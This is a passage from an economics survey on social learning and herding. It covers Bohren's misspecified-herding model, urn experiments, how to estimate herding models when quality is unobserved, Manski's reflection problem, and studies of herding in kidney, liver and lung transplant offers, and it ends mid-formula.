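Bohren (2016), in *Informational herding with model misspecification*, uses a single model to cover both too much and too little trust in others' choices. A share c of people see all earlier choices, and the rest see only their own signals. Those who see the choices believe this share is ĉ, which may be wrong. Eyster and Rabin's case is c = 1 and ĉ = 0, where everyone sees the earlier choices but thinks their predecessors saw only their own signals.

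Suppose that signals are right 70 percent of the time and half of the people can see earlier choices. Once there is a herd, everyone who can see it joins it, and the others go on following their signals. A person who goes against the herd must be one of these others, so her choice shifts the odds by a full signal, a factor of 7/3. A person who goes along with it may only be copying. With p as the precision of signals, her choice multiplies the odds in the herd's favour by

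[ĉ + (1 − ĉ)p] / [ĉ + (1 − ĉ)(1 − p)].

On average, 85 of every 100 people follow a herd on the right option, and 65 of every 100 follow one on the wrong option. Each person who follows a herd is therefore weak evidence that it is right, and each person who doesn't is stronger evidence that it is wrong. Whether a herd lasts depends on whether the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it.

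| Believed share who copy (true share 50%) | Effect on the odds of one person going along | Herd on the right option | Herd on the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 2.33 | Can last forever | Can last forever |
| 50% | × 1.31 | Can last forever | Always breaks |
| 90% | × 1.04 | Always breaks | Always breaks |

In this example, people are certain to learn the truth if ĉ is between about 28 and 69 percent. Below that range, they mistake copies for new evidence, and a wrong belief can become permanent. Above it, they dismiss almost every conforming choice as a copy but count each dissenting one fully as evidence, so their beliefs swing back and forth forever. Bohren proves that, in general, two such thresholds exist and the true share always lies between them, so small errors about that share do no harm in the long run.

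Underweighting others' choices can thus have very different effects, depending on the form it takes. People learn the truth in Goeree and colleagues' model, where they trust their own signals too much but interpret the crowd correctly. In Bohren's model, they use their own signals correctly but may misread the crowd so badly that they never settle on an answer.

In Bohren's model, if parents are rational, a health campaign will eventually overturn a herd of parents who refuse a vaccine, no matter when the campaign starts. If parents overcount one another's refusals, they become more convinced that they are right to refuse as the herd grows. Bohren therefore concludes that the authorities should release information immediately and often.

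### When copying helps

Agranov and colleagues tested whether seeing other people's choices is useful even when the choices contain no new information. People in groups of eight each guessed 20 times per game whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. After every guess, each person received a new ball whose color matched the majority in the urn 60 percent of the time. In one treatment everyone could see everyone's balls, and in another they could also see everyone's past guesses. Rational people would do equally well in both, since they need only count the balls.

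Participants were right about 5 percentage points more often when they could also see the group's guesses. They sometimes miscounted the balls, especially when the numbers of red and green were close. In those cases they chose the majority colour 73 percent of the time without the guesses and 79 percent with them. People miscount in different ways, so the group's guesses help each person check their own. The 5-point difference is statistically fragile, however, because its standard error is 2.8 points and only three sessions, all online, tested the treatment without guesses.

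To measure how much people relied on each source, Agranov and colleagues fitted another logit model, in which a person chooses red with probability

1 / [1 + e^(−(βS + γA))].

A is +1 if another participant, whom she picks at random, guessed red in the previous round, and −1 if that person guessed green. S is the number of red balls minus the number of green balls, divided by the total number of balls raised to the power ψ. When all the balls are visible, a rational person would care only about the difference between red and green, so ψ and γ would both be zero.

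The estimates for that treatment are β = 1.27, γ = 0.65 and ψ = 0.63. When the balls are evenly split, a person agrees 66 percent of the time with the participant she looks at. With this value of ψ, a lead of two balls has about twelve times as much weight when there are two balls as when there are a hundred, although the evidence is equally strong in both cases.

In other treatments people saw only their own balls, so others' guesses did contain new information. The estimate of γ rose to 0.97, and a person whose own balls were evenly split now agreed with the other participant 72 percent of the time. Seeing the guesses raised people's accuracy by 7.6 percentage points over using their own balls alone, but they still did worse than people who could see everyone's balls.

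Groups of eight did no better than groups of four when people saw only one another's guesses, but 6.5 points better when they also saw all the balls. Theoretical work by Harel and colleagues suggests that this is because, even among rational people, the guesses overlap so much that adding members barely speeds up learning in the long run. A group can also be too small for copying to help. Evdokimov and Garfagnini ran a similar repeated game with pairs and found no significant difference between those who could see each other's guesses and those who could not.

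## How can the model be estimated when the common value is never observed?

A record of sequential choices about a donated kidney might include the donor's age, each patient's tissue match and the queue position of the patient who accepted it. It leaves out the private signals, such as what each patient's doctor thought of the kidney, and the state, which here is any part of the kidney's quality that the recorded measures miss.

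When a kidney's quality is missing from the data, patients may not know it either, which gives them a reason to learn from one another's refusals. But they may know something that the database omits, such as an alarming biopsy result that every hospital received, and they might then all refuse the kidney without learning anything from one another. Patients' choices look alike in both cases, and telling the cases apart is the hardest part of estimation.

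### Building the likelihood

The *likelihood* is the probability that a model gives to the recorded choices for particular values of its parameters. Let π be the prior probability of state H. For one object that several people choose in turn whether to adopt, the likelihood is

π × ∏ Pr(cᵢ | hᵢ, xᵢ, H) + (1 − π) × ∏ Pr(cᵢ | hᵢ, xᵢ, L).

Here cᵢ is the choice of person i, hᵢ is the list of choices before hers, xᵢ stands for the recorded characteristics of the person and the object, and ∏ means multiplying across people. If the states and signals for different objects are independent, the likelihood of the whole data set is the product of these sums across objects.

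To find the probabilities, the researcher works through each line in order. For each person, the researcher takes the social belief, works out which signals would lead someone with that belief to adopt, and calculates how probable those signals are in each state. This gives the probability of the person's actual choice in each state, and the researcher uses the ratio of these two probabilities to update the social belief for the next person by Bayes' rule.

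Suppose that signals are right 70 percent of the time (p = 0.7), that the states are equally likely, and that one person in ten chooses by tossing a coin. Everyone knows this share but not who the coin-tossers are. The first person adopts with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68 in state H and 0.32 in state L. The second also follows her signal unless she tosses a coin, so her probabilities are the same. After two adoptions, the third person adopts whatever her signal is, unless she tosses a coin and it comes up "reject", which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 in either state.

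| Choice | Social belief in H beforehand | Probability in H | Probability in L | Product so far in H | Product so far in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person adopts | 50% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.680 | 0.320 |
| Second person adopts | 68% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.462 | 0.102 |
| Third person rejects | 82% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.005 |

The average of the last two products is 0.014, which is the likelihood of adopt, adopt, reject. The researcher calculates the likelihood for every object in the same way, multiplies these likelihoods together, and repeats this with other values of p and other shares of coin-tossers. The *maximum likelihood* estimates are the values that give the largest product.

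The researcher has to multiply the probabilities of people's choices within each state, then average over the states. Suppose two people follow their own signals and cannot see each other. The probability that both adopt is 0.7² = 0.49 in state H and 0.3² = 0.09 in state L, which averages to 0.29. Each person adopts half the time overall, so averaging first would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The correct figure is higher because both signals depend on the same state. A researcher who used 0.25 would find that people agreed more often than the model predicted, and might mistake this for learning.

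Private signals are different, because each belongs to one person. The researcher can average over them separately for each person before multiplying. Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, builds the likelihood for American kidney offers in this way. If the patient in position R is the first to accept, and hidden quality θ has density f, the probability of this outcome is

∫ Pr(1 refuses | θ) × … × Pr(R − 1 refuses | θ) × Pr(R accepts | θ) × f(θ) dθ.

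Quality is continuous here, so an integral replaces the sum over H and L. Each probability in the integral is already an average over the signals the patient might have received.

In their model of guesses about an urn, Agranov and colleagues also average inside the product, because they do not know which other participant a person looked at. Each person looks at someone afresh in every round, so what is unknown about one guess has no bearing on the next. The likelihood printed in *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision* (Doval, Echenique and colleagues, 2024) includes neither kind of average. It multiplies the probabilities of refusals and acceptances given each patient's signal. The researchers do not observe these signals, so anyone applying the formula must also average over signals and states.

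The calculation also depends on what people know about their predecessors. In Zhang's model, a patient cannot tell whether the one before her refused a well-matched or a badly matched kidney. She knows only how demanding patients at that place in the queue tend to be, and she averages over the possibilities. Doval and colleagues assume that patients know the relevant characteristics of those ahead of them, which makes the calculation easier.

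### Choices that the 1992 model rules out

Without coin-tossers, the third person in the example would never reject, so the sequence adopt, adopt, reject would have probability zero for every value of p. If the data contained even one such sequence, the likelihood of the whole data set would be zero for every p, and the researcher could not estimate p.

Researchers therefore have to add to the model some other reason for people to go against the crowd. The simplest is to assume that some people decide by tossing a coin. These people reject equally often in both states, so later people learn nothing from a rejection during a cascade, and the cascade continues.

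Another way is to give each person a random private value, known as a taste shock. Zhang does this for transplant patients, as do Doval and colleagues. A patient may, for example, be temporarily unfit for surgery. With the distribution they assume for the shocks, the probability of accepting follows the logit formula from the laboratory studies, so it is never zero or one. Someone with a bad signal expects to gain less from accepting, so a smaller shock is enough to make her refuse. Going against the crowd therefore still reveals something about a person's signal.

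Continuous signals also help, because somebody may receive one strong enough to outweigh the crowd. Cipriani and Guarino include both continuous signals and traders who buy and sell at random in their model of share trading. They point out that continuous signals also make the likelihood easier to maximize, because with two-valued signals it can jump when a parameter changes slightly.

The coin-tossing example has a jump of this kind. Suppose the first person has adopted. If the prior is just below 52.3 percent, the second person follows her own signal and rejects with probability 43 percent. If the prior is just above that, a low signal no longer makes her reject, and she rejects only on the toss of a coin, with probability 5 percent. A computer search that follows the slope of the likelihood cannot handle this jump. If signals were continuous, she would need a slightly worse signal to reject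 when the prior was slightly higher, so the probability of rejection would change smoothly.

Choosing a remedy also means making an assumption about how people behave. People should ignore a dissenter who chose at random but pay close attention to one who had a strong signal. Researchers who choose different remedies can therefore reach different conclusions from the same data about how much people learned.

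### Separating the prior from signal precision

A parameter is *identified* if different values of it would produce different patterns in the data. Suppose two people choose without seeing each other, and each adopts 46 percent of the time. A prior of 40 percent with signals that are right 70 percent of the time would produce this rate, and so would a prior of 45 percent with signals that are right 90 percent of the time. But the two people would agree 58 percent of the time in the first case and 82 percent in the second. The rate of agreement therefore identifies the signals' precision and, given that precision, the adoption rate identifies the prior.

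Estimation is harder if the researcher does not know how confident people have to be before they adopt. This threshold is one half in the simplest 1992 model, but a surgeon may want to be 80 percent sure that an organ is good. De Mel, Munshi and colleagues (2019), in *Herding in Quality Assessment*, show that refusal rates at British transplant centres cannot identify both the threshold and the prior, which is the share of organs that are good. If the researcher assumes a larger share of good organs, centres that follow their own assessments should refuse less often. But a higher threshold makes more centres ignore their assessments and refuse automatically, which brings the predicted refusal rate back to the recorded one.

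De Mel and colleagues therefore take the prior from outside the model. Medical researchers had used the results of past transplants to build indices of how risky each organ is. De Mel and colleagues use such an index to estimate how each centre's refusals rise with risk when the centre is first in line and has nobody to learn from. They treat an organ near the top of the index as certainly bad and one near the bottom as certainly good, which gives them each centre's ability to recognize both kinds. They can then work out the share of good organs from the refusals of organs in between. The accuracy of the estimates depends on this treatment of the index, which predicts outcomes imperfectly.

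Some parameters cannot be separated even in principle. In Zhang's model, a patient's utility depends on hidden quality multiplied by a weight, so measuring quality on a different scale and adjusting the weight to match would not change anyone's choices. Zhang therefore fixes the mean of hidden quality at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, and estimates the weight and the spread of the signals. Zhang also sets the discount factor, which determines how much patients care about the future, at 0.95. The estimate of patients' attitude to risk depends on the assumption that quality and signals are normally distributed.

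### Separating learning from hidden quality and selection

Researchers can use the order of choices to tell whether people learn from one another. In the coin-tossing example, two adoptions and one rejection can come in three orders. If people could not see one another's choices, each order would have probability 0.109. When they can, the probability of adopt, adopt, reject falls to 0.014, because the first two adoptions start a cascade that only a coin-tosser would break. The other two orders stay at 0.109. If everyone except the researcher knew the object's quality, the order would not affect the probability among people with the same characteristics.

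Cipriani and Guarino use this. Easley and colleagues had earlier assumed that informed traders knew for certain what a share was worth, so only the numbers of purchases, sales and periods without trade in a day mattered. When signals can be wrong and traders can learn from one another, the order of these events matters too.

Organ offers do not allow this comparison, because the queue ends at the first acceptance, so everyone earlier has refused. A researcher can see whether acceptance becomes less likely further down the queue, but this can happen even if patients learn nothing from earlier refusals. Suppose that half of all kidneys are good, and that each patient accepts a good one with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3, regardless of what others did. The first patient accepts 50 percent of offers. Good kidneys tend to be accepted early, so only 30 percent of those that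 reach the second patient are good, and he accepts 42 percent. The third accepts 36 percent. This effect is *selection*, and a researcher who overlooked it would conclude that patients were learning from refusals.

Zhang's likelihood allows for selection because it multiplies the patients' probabilities before averaging over hidden quality. Zhang also uses variation in the same patient's queue position across kidneys. If a patient is less willing to accept when more people have refused, her fixed characteristics cannot explain the difference. Zhang controls for tissue match and for how long the kidney has been on ice. De Mel and colleagues object that such controls are always imperfect. Kidneys that travel far down the queue are worse on average, suit the patients there less well and have had more time to deteriorate. Any of these differences that the model does not capture will look like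 learning.

To test whether patients know more than the data show, Zhang estimates a version of the model in which signals contain no error, so every patient knows the hidden quality exactly and has nothing to learn from refusals. This version fits significantly worse. But the test compares only two extremes, because the model has a single hidden quality that either everyone knows or nobody does. Patients might share some unrecorded knowledge and still be unsure about the rest. The test does not rule this out, and the shared knowledge could inflate the estimated effect of learning.

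De Mel and colleagues look for evidence at a single position in the queue, where centres differ in who came before them. Suppose that half of all organs are good, that the first two centres assess organs correctly 70 percent of the time, and that the third does so 90 percent of the time. If each centre follows its own assessment, the third refuses 78 percent of the organs that reach it. If either of the first two were correct 80 percent of the time instead, the third would refuse 82 percent, because a more accurate centre passes on a smaller share of good organs.

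Suppose the centres also learn from refusals, and accept only organs they think are at least 65 percent likely to be good. After one refusal, the second centre refuses every organ regardless of its own assessment, so it passes on the same mix of organs it received. The third centre assesses organs accurately enough to keep relying on its own judgement. Improving the first centre's assessments raises the third's refusal rate from 66 to 74 percent, but improving the second's has no effect. Selection alone would give the first two centres equal influence on the third. De Mel and colleagues find that, for kidneys, the first centre has more influence, as their herding model predicts.

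Pairs of kidneys from the same donor could provide another test, because the donor's hidden characteristics cannot explain why one kidney is accepted sooner than the other. Zhang compares the kidneys in 58 such pairs. On average, the one accepted earlier in the queue went to the 30th patient and the other to the 45th. But sorting each pair this way creates a gap even if patients learn nothing from each other. If every patient independently accepted with probability 3 percent, the earlier kidney would go to about the 17th patient on average and the later one to the 50th. A stronger test would be to find a kidney that was refused for a reason unrelated to its quality, such as a patient being ill that day, and check whether later patients became less willing to accept it than the other kidney from the same donor.

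A change in the voting rules can help more. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) studies committees that advise the US drug regulator and that switched from voting in turn to voting simultaneously. Members who vote simultaneously cannot react to one another's votes, so their agreement reflects only what they already have in common. With p = 0.7 and equally likely states, three members who follow their own signals are unanimous 37 percent of the time. If they vote in turn and the third copies the first two when they agree, they are unanimous 58 percent of the time. The difference in agreement between the two rules measures the effect of seeing earlier votes, provided that the questions and the discussion before the vote have not also changed. It does not show why members follow one another, since simultaneous voting would also weaken the effect of a wish to conform.

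Researchers sometimes find out the state later, for example when a borrower repays a loan or defaults. They can then measure directly how often the first person was right, without averaging over the states. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2019), in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, describe how to use later observations of the state when it keeps changing and people in a network estimate it repeatedly. The researcher regresses each person's estimate on her neighbours' previous estimates and on the true state. The coefficients show how much weight the person gives to each neighbour and to her own signal. If people are Bayesian, the researcher can then infer the precision of each person's signals from the errors in their estimates.

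Outcomes are often missing for the objects that people turned down. Doval and colleagues point out that medical studies comparing survival across positions in the queue include only organs that somebody accepted. The results therefore cannot show whether the rejected organs would have done well.

### The reflection problem

Many data sets record how groups of people behaved but not the order in which they chose. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows how little a researcher can learn from them about imitation. Suppose that a person's behaviour y depends on the average behaviour m of her group and on some characteristic z of her own, such as income:

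y = βm + γz.

The researcher wants to know β, the strength of imitation. But m is itself the average of the group members' behaviour. Averaging both sides over the group gives m = βm + γz̄, where z̄ is the group's average income, so

m = γz̄ / (1 − β).

If everyone in a group has the same income, z equals z̄ and the data determine only the ratio γ/(1 − β). Suppose that each extra unit of income is associated with 0.6 more units of the behaviour. The data would be the same whether there is no imitation (β = 0, γ = 0.6) or imitation accounts for half of the effect (β = 0.5, γ = 0.3). If instead every group has the same average income, m does not vary between groups, and its effect cannot be distinguished from a constant.

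Manski calls this the *reflection problem* and compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. An observer who knows nothing about optics cannot tell from the movements alone what connects the two, however many times they watch.

In this linear model, the researcher can identify β only if z varies within groups and its average differs between them. Suppose a person's own income has an effect of 0.3, and a one-unit difference in her group's average income adds another 0.3. The formulas then give β = 0.5. This calculation assumes that the group's average income has no direct effect on its members, as it might if richer areas had better schools. It also rules out what Manski (2006) calls *correlated effects*, in which members of a group behave alike because they face similar circumstances.

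Sequential data avoid the circular part of the problem because the first patient in a queue cannot respond to the tenth, so the researcher knows which way any influence must run. The researcher also has to know who could see whom. Manski shows that a researcher who does not know how people form their reference groups cannot infer this from their behaviour, or even establish that they influence one another. Organ allocation rules provide this information, since everyone who receives an offer knows that those ahead of her refused. But knowing the order of choices does not remove correlated effects. The patients may all know something about an organ's quality that the researcher does not, so studies of queues also need the further evidence described above.

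### Finding the estimates

The researcher has to recalculate the beliefs and decision rules of everyone in the data for each trial set of parameters, because each person's choice depends on how she interprets the earlier choices. Cipriani and Guarino do this for every trading period of every day. They search for the highest likelihood with two methods, which give the same estimates. One compares the likelihood at several sets of parameter values and moves away from the worst. The other repeatedly combines and alters the best sets found so far.

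A patient can refuse a kidney in the hope of a better one, so for each trial set of parameters Zhang first has to calculate what waiting is worth to each kind of patient. The integrals over quality and signals have no simple formula, so Zhang approximates them by *simulated maximum likelihood*. For each kidney, Zhang draws a hidden quality at random, draws many possible signals around it for each patient, and calculates the probability of the recorded choices. Zhang repeats this with other draws of quality and averages the results. All the patients in a queue have to face the same draw of quality, for the same reason that the sum over states stands outside the product.

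De Mel and colleagues use the *simulated method of moments*, which looks for parameter values that reproduce selected averages in the data. After using the risk indices, they have only the threshold left to estimate. They simulate the centres' decisions with different thresholds and choose the one at which the refusal rate in second place matches the recorded rate. This avoids the problem of impossible choices. In their model a herding centre never accepts, so a single acceptance by one would make the likelihood zero, but it changes an average only slightly. The drawback is that an average uses less of the information in the data, since very different sequences of decisions can have the same refusal rate.

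| Study | Hidden state | Private signals | Why people may go against the crowd | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Kidney quality, continuous | Continuous | Strong signals or taste shocks | Simulated maximum likelihood |
| Cipriani and Guarino | Good news, bad news or no news about a share | Continuous | Strong signals or random trading | Maximum likelihood |
| De Mel and colleagues | Good or bad organ | Two-valued | A more able centre may still trust its own assessment | Simulated method of moments |
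| Doval and colleagues | High or low lung quality | Two-valued | Taste shocks | Maximum likelihood |

Before trusting such estimates, a researcher can simulate data from the model with known parameters and check that the method recovers them. Cipriani and Guarino did this, and the method recovered the parameters. A failure would have meant that the parameters were not identified or that the search had stopped in the wrong place. But recovery shows only that the method works when the model is true, not that real traders behave as the model assumes.

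To test the model, the researcher needs predictions that the estimation did not already guarantee. De Mel and colleagues assume that every centre follows its own assessment when it is first in line. They check afterwards that the estimated threshold is low enough for every centre to accept after a good assessment and high enough for it to refuse after a bad one. They also find that the herding model correctly predicts more individual decisions than a model in which centres ignore earlier refusals.

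### When people are not Bayesian

All four models assume that people use Bayes' rule correctly. People often fail to do so in laboratory experiments, and the calculations are harder outside the laboratory. *Sequential Naive Learning* (2021) cites work by Hazla, Jadbabaie, Mossel and Rahimian showing that Bayesian updating can require enormous computation when people learn from one another. If a researcher wrongly assumes Bayesian updating, the model may give the wrong answer even when it fits the data well.

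Suppose that signals are right 70 percent of the time and nobody chooses at random, but everyone counts her own signal as two and a half signals. This is close to what Goeree and colleagues estimated in the laboratory. After two adoptions, a third person with a low signal rejects, although a Bayesian would adopt. A researcher might instead assume that everyone is Bayesian except for some people who toss coins. That model would reproduce the first three people's choices exactly if signals were right 90 percent of the time and half of the people tossed coins. Because earlier adoptions would often be random, even a Bayesian third person would trust her own signal over two of them.

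With that estimate, the researcher would badly misjudge the benefits of sharing information. If signals were right 90 percent of the time, a majority of three shared signals would be right 97 percent of the time, but the actual figure would be 78 percent. The two explanations first predict different behavior for the fourth person. After three adoptions, people who overweight their own signals all adopt, while a quarter of people in the researcher's model reject. The researcher could therefore detect the mistake with data on longer sequences, but only by considering the other explanation.

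In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord estimate a committee model in which some members vote based only on their own assessments and others also take account of earlier votes. The second group can be either fully Bayesian or prone to the redundancy neglect that Eyster and Rabin describe.

Such explanations are easier to distinguish in a laboratory, where the researcher knows the signals. Agranov and colleagues can look at rounds in which a person has seen equal numbers of red and green balls. The balls then favour neither colour, so if she is more likely to choose red when more of the others have just chosen red, she must be responding to their guesses.

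In the field, knowing the state afterwards can partly make up for not knowing the signals. The regression that Dasaratha and colleagues propose estimates the weights people use, and it works for any rule in which those weights stay constant over time. A researcher can therefore estimate the weights without assuming that people are Bayesian, then test whether they match the weights implied by Bayes' rule or by redundancy neglect.

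## What do estimates from organ offers show?

When an organ donor dies, the allocation service ranks the patients who could use each organ and offers it to them in order until someone accepts. A patient who receives an offer therefore knows that those ranked above her have refused it, even if nobody tells her why. Zhang considers kidney offers perhaps the cleanest setting for studying how people learn from others' choices. The ranking follows known rules, patients have little time or opportunity to confer, and they don't accept kidneys to follow fashion.

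Unlike in the 1992 models, the first acceptance of an organ ends the queue, so people can learn only from refusals, and the social belief that the organ is good can only fall. The only possible wrong herd is therefore one that refuses a good organ, which may then be wasted. Learning from refusals can also help patients avoid bad organs. Three studies have tried to measure both effects.

### Kidneys in Texas

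In 2006, 32,381 new patients joined the American waiting list for kidneys, and surgeons transplanted 10,659 kidneys from deceased donors. More than 10 percent of deceased donors' kidneys went to waste after repeated refusals. Zhang studies kidneys of blood type A that a large Texas organisation offered to 338 patients. They made 9,384 decisions and accepted 2.9 percent of the offers. On average, the patient who accepted a kidney was 34th in the queue, had already refused 15 other kidneys and had waited 209 days.

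Acceptance falls and then rises along the queue, whereas herding alone would make it fall steadily. About 10 percent of patients in first place accept, mostly because a perfect tissue match moves a patient to the top. Patients in places 2 to 13 almost always refuse. Acceptance then rises a little, and it rises sharply near the end. Part of this rise comes from how the sample was put together. It contains 275 kidneys and 275 acceptances, so it leaves out the kidneys that everyone refused, which are the ones herding may have wasted. Any kidney in the sample that reached 70th place was therefore bound to be accepted soon.

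Patients near the back may also accept more readily because they have less hope of a better offer. Zhang therefore models the decision as a choice between accepting this kidney and waiting. The value of the transplant depends on the kidney's hidden quality, the tissue match and the time the kidney has spent on ice. The value of waiting depends on how the patient's health is likely to change and on which kidneys she can expect later, which depends on what the patients ahead of her refuse.

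Because patients can wait, a refusal does not always mean the signal was bad. Suppose hidden quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each signal equals quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. A patient's best estimate of quality is then half of her signal. The first patient expects good offers soon, so she accepts only if her estimate is above 1. Her signal is 1.5, so her estimate is 0.75 and she refuses.

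If the second patient knows the first patient's standard but not her signal, he learns from her refusal only that the signal was below 2, and his estimate falls from 0 to −0.11. If she tells him her signal, his estimate rises to 0.75. A refusal lowers his estimate more when her standard is lower. If she had been willing to take any kidney that seemed better than average, her refusal would have lowered his estimate to −0.56.

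Zhang estimates versions of the model in which patients learn nothing from one another, see only earlier refusals, or see all earlier signals. The version with only refusals fits the data better than the other two, and better than the version, described earlier, in which every patient knows the kidney's true quality.

In Zhang's simulations, patients use kidneys much more efficiently when they know the reasons for earlier refusals, because they can then disregard a refusal from someone who was badly matched or could wait. Doval and colleagues report that Zhang also finds that fewer kidneys go to waste if patients learn nothing from one another.

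### Herding among British transplant centres

De Mel and colleagues study all the livers and kidneys from deceased donors that the British health service offered between 2006 and 2015. Here the decision-makers are hospitals, eight for livers and 24 for kidneys, and each has 45 minutes to answer an offer. A liver stays usable for at most 12 hours and a kidney for 18, so queues rarely go beyond eight centres. American services keep a kidney for up to 48 hours. The British service discarded 40 percent of the livers and 22 percent of the kidneys.

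To separate herding from the decline in organ quality along the queue, De Mel and colleagues compare centres at the same position in the queue and use differences in how well centres tell good organs from bad.

De Mel and colleagues infer a centre's ability from how often it refuses organs when it is first in line, which ranges from about 30 to 80 percent. An able centre refuses more often than others if most organs are bad, and less often if most are good. To tell which case applies, they look at how often the next centre refuses, which should be higher after an able centre because the organs it leaves are worse. For livers, the next centre refuses more after a centre that often refuses, so they take a high refusal rate as a sign of ability. For kidneys, it refuses more after a centre that often accepts, so they take a low rate as the sign.

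They first test which second centres react most to an able predecessor. The table shows how often the second centre refuses if half of all organs are good and centres accept any organ they think is at least 50 percent likely to be good.

| Second centre's accuracy | What it uses | After a first centre that is 60% accurate | After a first centre that is 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Its own assessment | 54% | 64% |
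| 90% | Its own assessment | 58% | 78% |
| 70% | Its assessment and the refusal | 54% | 100% |
| 90% | Its assessment and the refusal | 58% | 78% |

If centres ignore each other's refusals, a more accurate second centre reacts more than a less accurate one, because it is better at noticing that the organs it is offered have become worse. If centres learn from refusals, the less accurate centre can react more, because it disregards its own judgement and refuses every organ that an able centre has refused.

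For livers, De Mel and colleagues find that less able second centres react more to the first centre's ability, as herding predicts. They estimate that if the first centre's ability rises by 10 percentage points, a second centre with an ability of 40 percent refuses about 11 points more often, and one with an ability of 70 percent only about 3 points more often. For kidneys, abler second centres react more. Because ability and refusal rates are related differently for kidneys, the model predicts this result with or without herding, so it is not evidence for or against herding.

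The second test is whether the first centre influences the third more than an equally able second centre does, as it should if some second centres herd. For kidneys, an extra 10 points of ability in the first centre raises the third centre's refusals by 3.5 points, compared with 2.2 points for the second centre. When the first two centres' abilities were within 10 points of each other, the effect is 6.4 points for the first centre and almost nothing for the second. The estimates for livers are too imprecise to use because centres in third place refused more than 90 percent of them.

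The evidence of herding comes from one test for livers and another for kidneys. A decline in organ quality along the queue would not by itself produce the pattern found in either test. De Mel and colleagues also find little sign that organs deteriorate or suit patients less well further down these short queues. After they adjust for an organ's recorded risk, the share of transplants that survive three years falls by only about half a percentage point with each place down the queue.

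The measure of ability is more open to question. A centre may accept many kidneys because it is less cautious than others, not because it judges them more accurately, and its refusals would then also be especially strong evidence against a kidney. The model rules this out by assuming that every centre has the same threshold for accepting. The kidney test does not depend entirely on that assumption, because if centres ignored earlier refusals, swapping the first two centres would not change the third's decision.

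### How many British organs does herding waste?

De Mel and colleagues then estimate the full model and put the share of good organs at 57 percent for livers and 60 percent for kidneys. A centre accepts a liver only if it is at least 87 percent sure that the liver is good, but 58 percent is enough for a kidney. At these thresholds the expected gain from a transplant equals the expected loss, so a bad liver must do about 6.7 times as much harm as a good one does good (0.87/0.13), compared with 1.4 times for a kidney. The difference makes sense because a failed liver transplant is usually fatal, while a patient whose new kidney fails can go back to dialysis.

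These estimates show when a centre would refuse an organ regardless of its own assessment. For livers, this is true of about 40 percent of centres in second place and nearly all by sixth. For kidneys, the share is just over 10 percent in second place, 50 percent in third and more than 90 percent by sixth. The model slightly overstates the pattern, since centres that the model predicts would always refuse did accept 9 percent of livers and 16 percent of kidneys.

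In their October 2019 draft, De Mel and colleagues report that centres ignore their own assessments in 66 percent of liver decisions and 54 percent of kidney decisions. The June 2020 version gives 42 and 32 percent, although the threshold estimates are the same. The two versions probably count the same behaviour differently. Centres that are first in line for an organ cannot herd, and they make 35 percent of the liver decisions and about 40 percent of the kidney decisions. Excluding their decisions when calculating the later percentages brings the results close to the earlier ones.

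De Mel and colleagues measure the waste by simulating what would happen if centres knew all the earlier assessments, and what would happen if they ignored earlier refusals. The 2019 draft adds a simulation in which every centre relies on the index of organ risk that De Mel and colleagues use to estimate the model.

| What centres use | Livers discarded | Kidneys discarded | Average risk of accepted livers | Average risk of accepted kidneys |
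|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own assessment and earlier refusals (actual) | 40% | 22% | 1.75 | 1.21 |
| All assessments so far | 36% | 20% | 1.75 | 1.21 |
| Own assessment only | 25% | 13% | 1.86 | 1.23 |
| The risk index | 37% | 15% | 1.72 | 1.19 |

Herding raises discards by only about 10 percent compared with centres sharing every assessment. Over the whole period, sharing would have prevented 467 of the 4,253 liver discards and 360 of the 3,582 kidney discards. If centres had ignored earlier refusals, they would have used 1,576 more livers and 1,471 more kidneys, but many of these would have been risky organs that a centre with all the assessments would have turned down. De Mel and colleagues conclude that herding mostly protects patients from bad organs.

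Two features of the British system limit the harm from herding. First, centres differ so much in ability that a good one often ends the herding. At least one centre herds for 41 percent of livers, and in 59 percent of those cases a later centre relies on its own assessment. Second, the queues are short. Only centres in third place or later can be misled by earlier centres' herding, and by fourth place most organs have already gone to a patient or become unusable.

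De Mel, Munshi and colleagues (2021), in *Herding with Heterogeneous Ability*, keep the main conclusions. In the abstract, they describe herding as common, without giving a percentage, and say that it does not substantially increase how often good organs are discarded or bad ones accepted. They emphasize differences in ability more, and warn that losses in the United States "might well be substantial".

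These simulations measure transplants against the centres' own standards, because De Mel and colleagues infer the threshold from what centres did. If the centres are too cautious, a patient may die because of a refusal that counts as correct. About a fifth of British patients die or become too ill for a transplant within five years of joining the list, but the model assigns the same payoff of zero to every patient who goes without an organ, however ill she is.

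The risk index looks like the best option for kidneys, because centres would discard far fewer and accept safer ones. The Keynes Fund, which financed the research, highlights this result on its project page, but the 2020 version of the paper leaves it out. The simulation assumes that the index contains more information than any centre has and that surgeons would rely on it completely, but a surgeon might know something about an organ that the index does not include.

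### A model of lung offers

Doval and colleagues use records from one of the largest American organ procurement organisations, which serves a region of 20 million people. Between January 2019 and December 2020, it offered lungs from 548 donors to 1,348 patients who needed two lungs. No patient accepted the lungs of 258 donors (47 percent), even though there were more than twice as many patients as donors. Surgeons leave unaccepted lungs in the donor.

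A patient and her doctors decide in two stages. Within an hour of the offer, they say whether they are interested, and about 96 percent say yes. They make a final decision when her turn comes, by which time they know her place in the queue. Doval and colleagues find that her place has no detectable effect on the initial answer but a clear effect on the final decision. After adjusting for the recorded characteristics of patients and donors, they estimate that each additional place down the queue lowers the odds of a final acceptance by about 5 percent, and ten places lower them by about 42 percent.

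They interpret this as evidence that patients learn from refusals. But selection could produce the same contrast between the two stages. Patients throughout the queue give a first answer about every set of lungs, but later patients make a final decision only about lungs that others have refused.

The structural model allows for both effects. Hidden quality θ is 1 if the lungs are of high quality and −1 if they are of low quality. A patient who accepts them receives utility

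x′β + γθ + ε,

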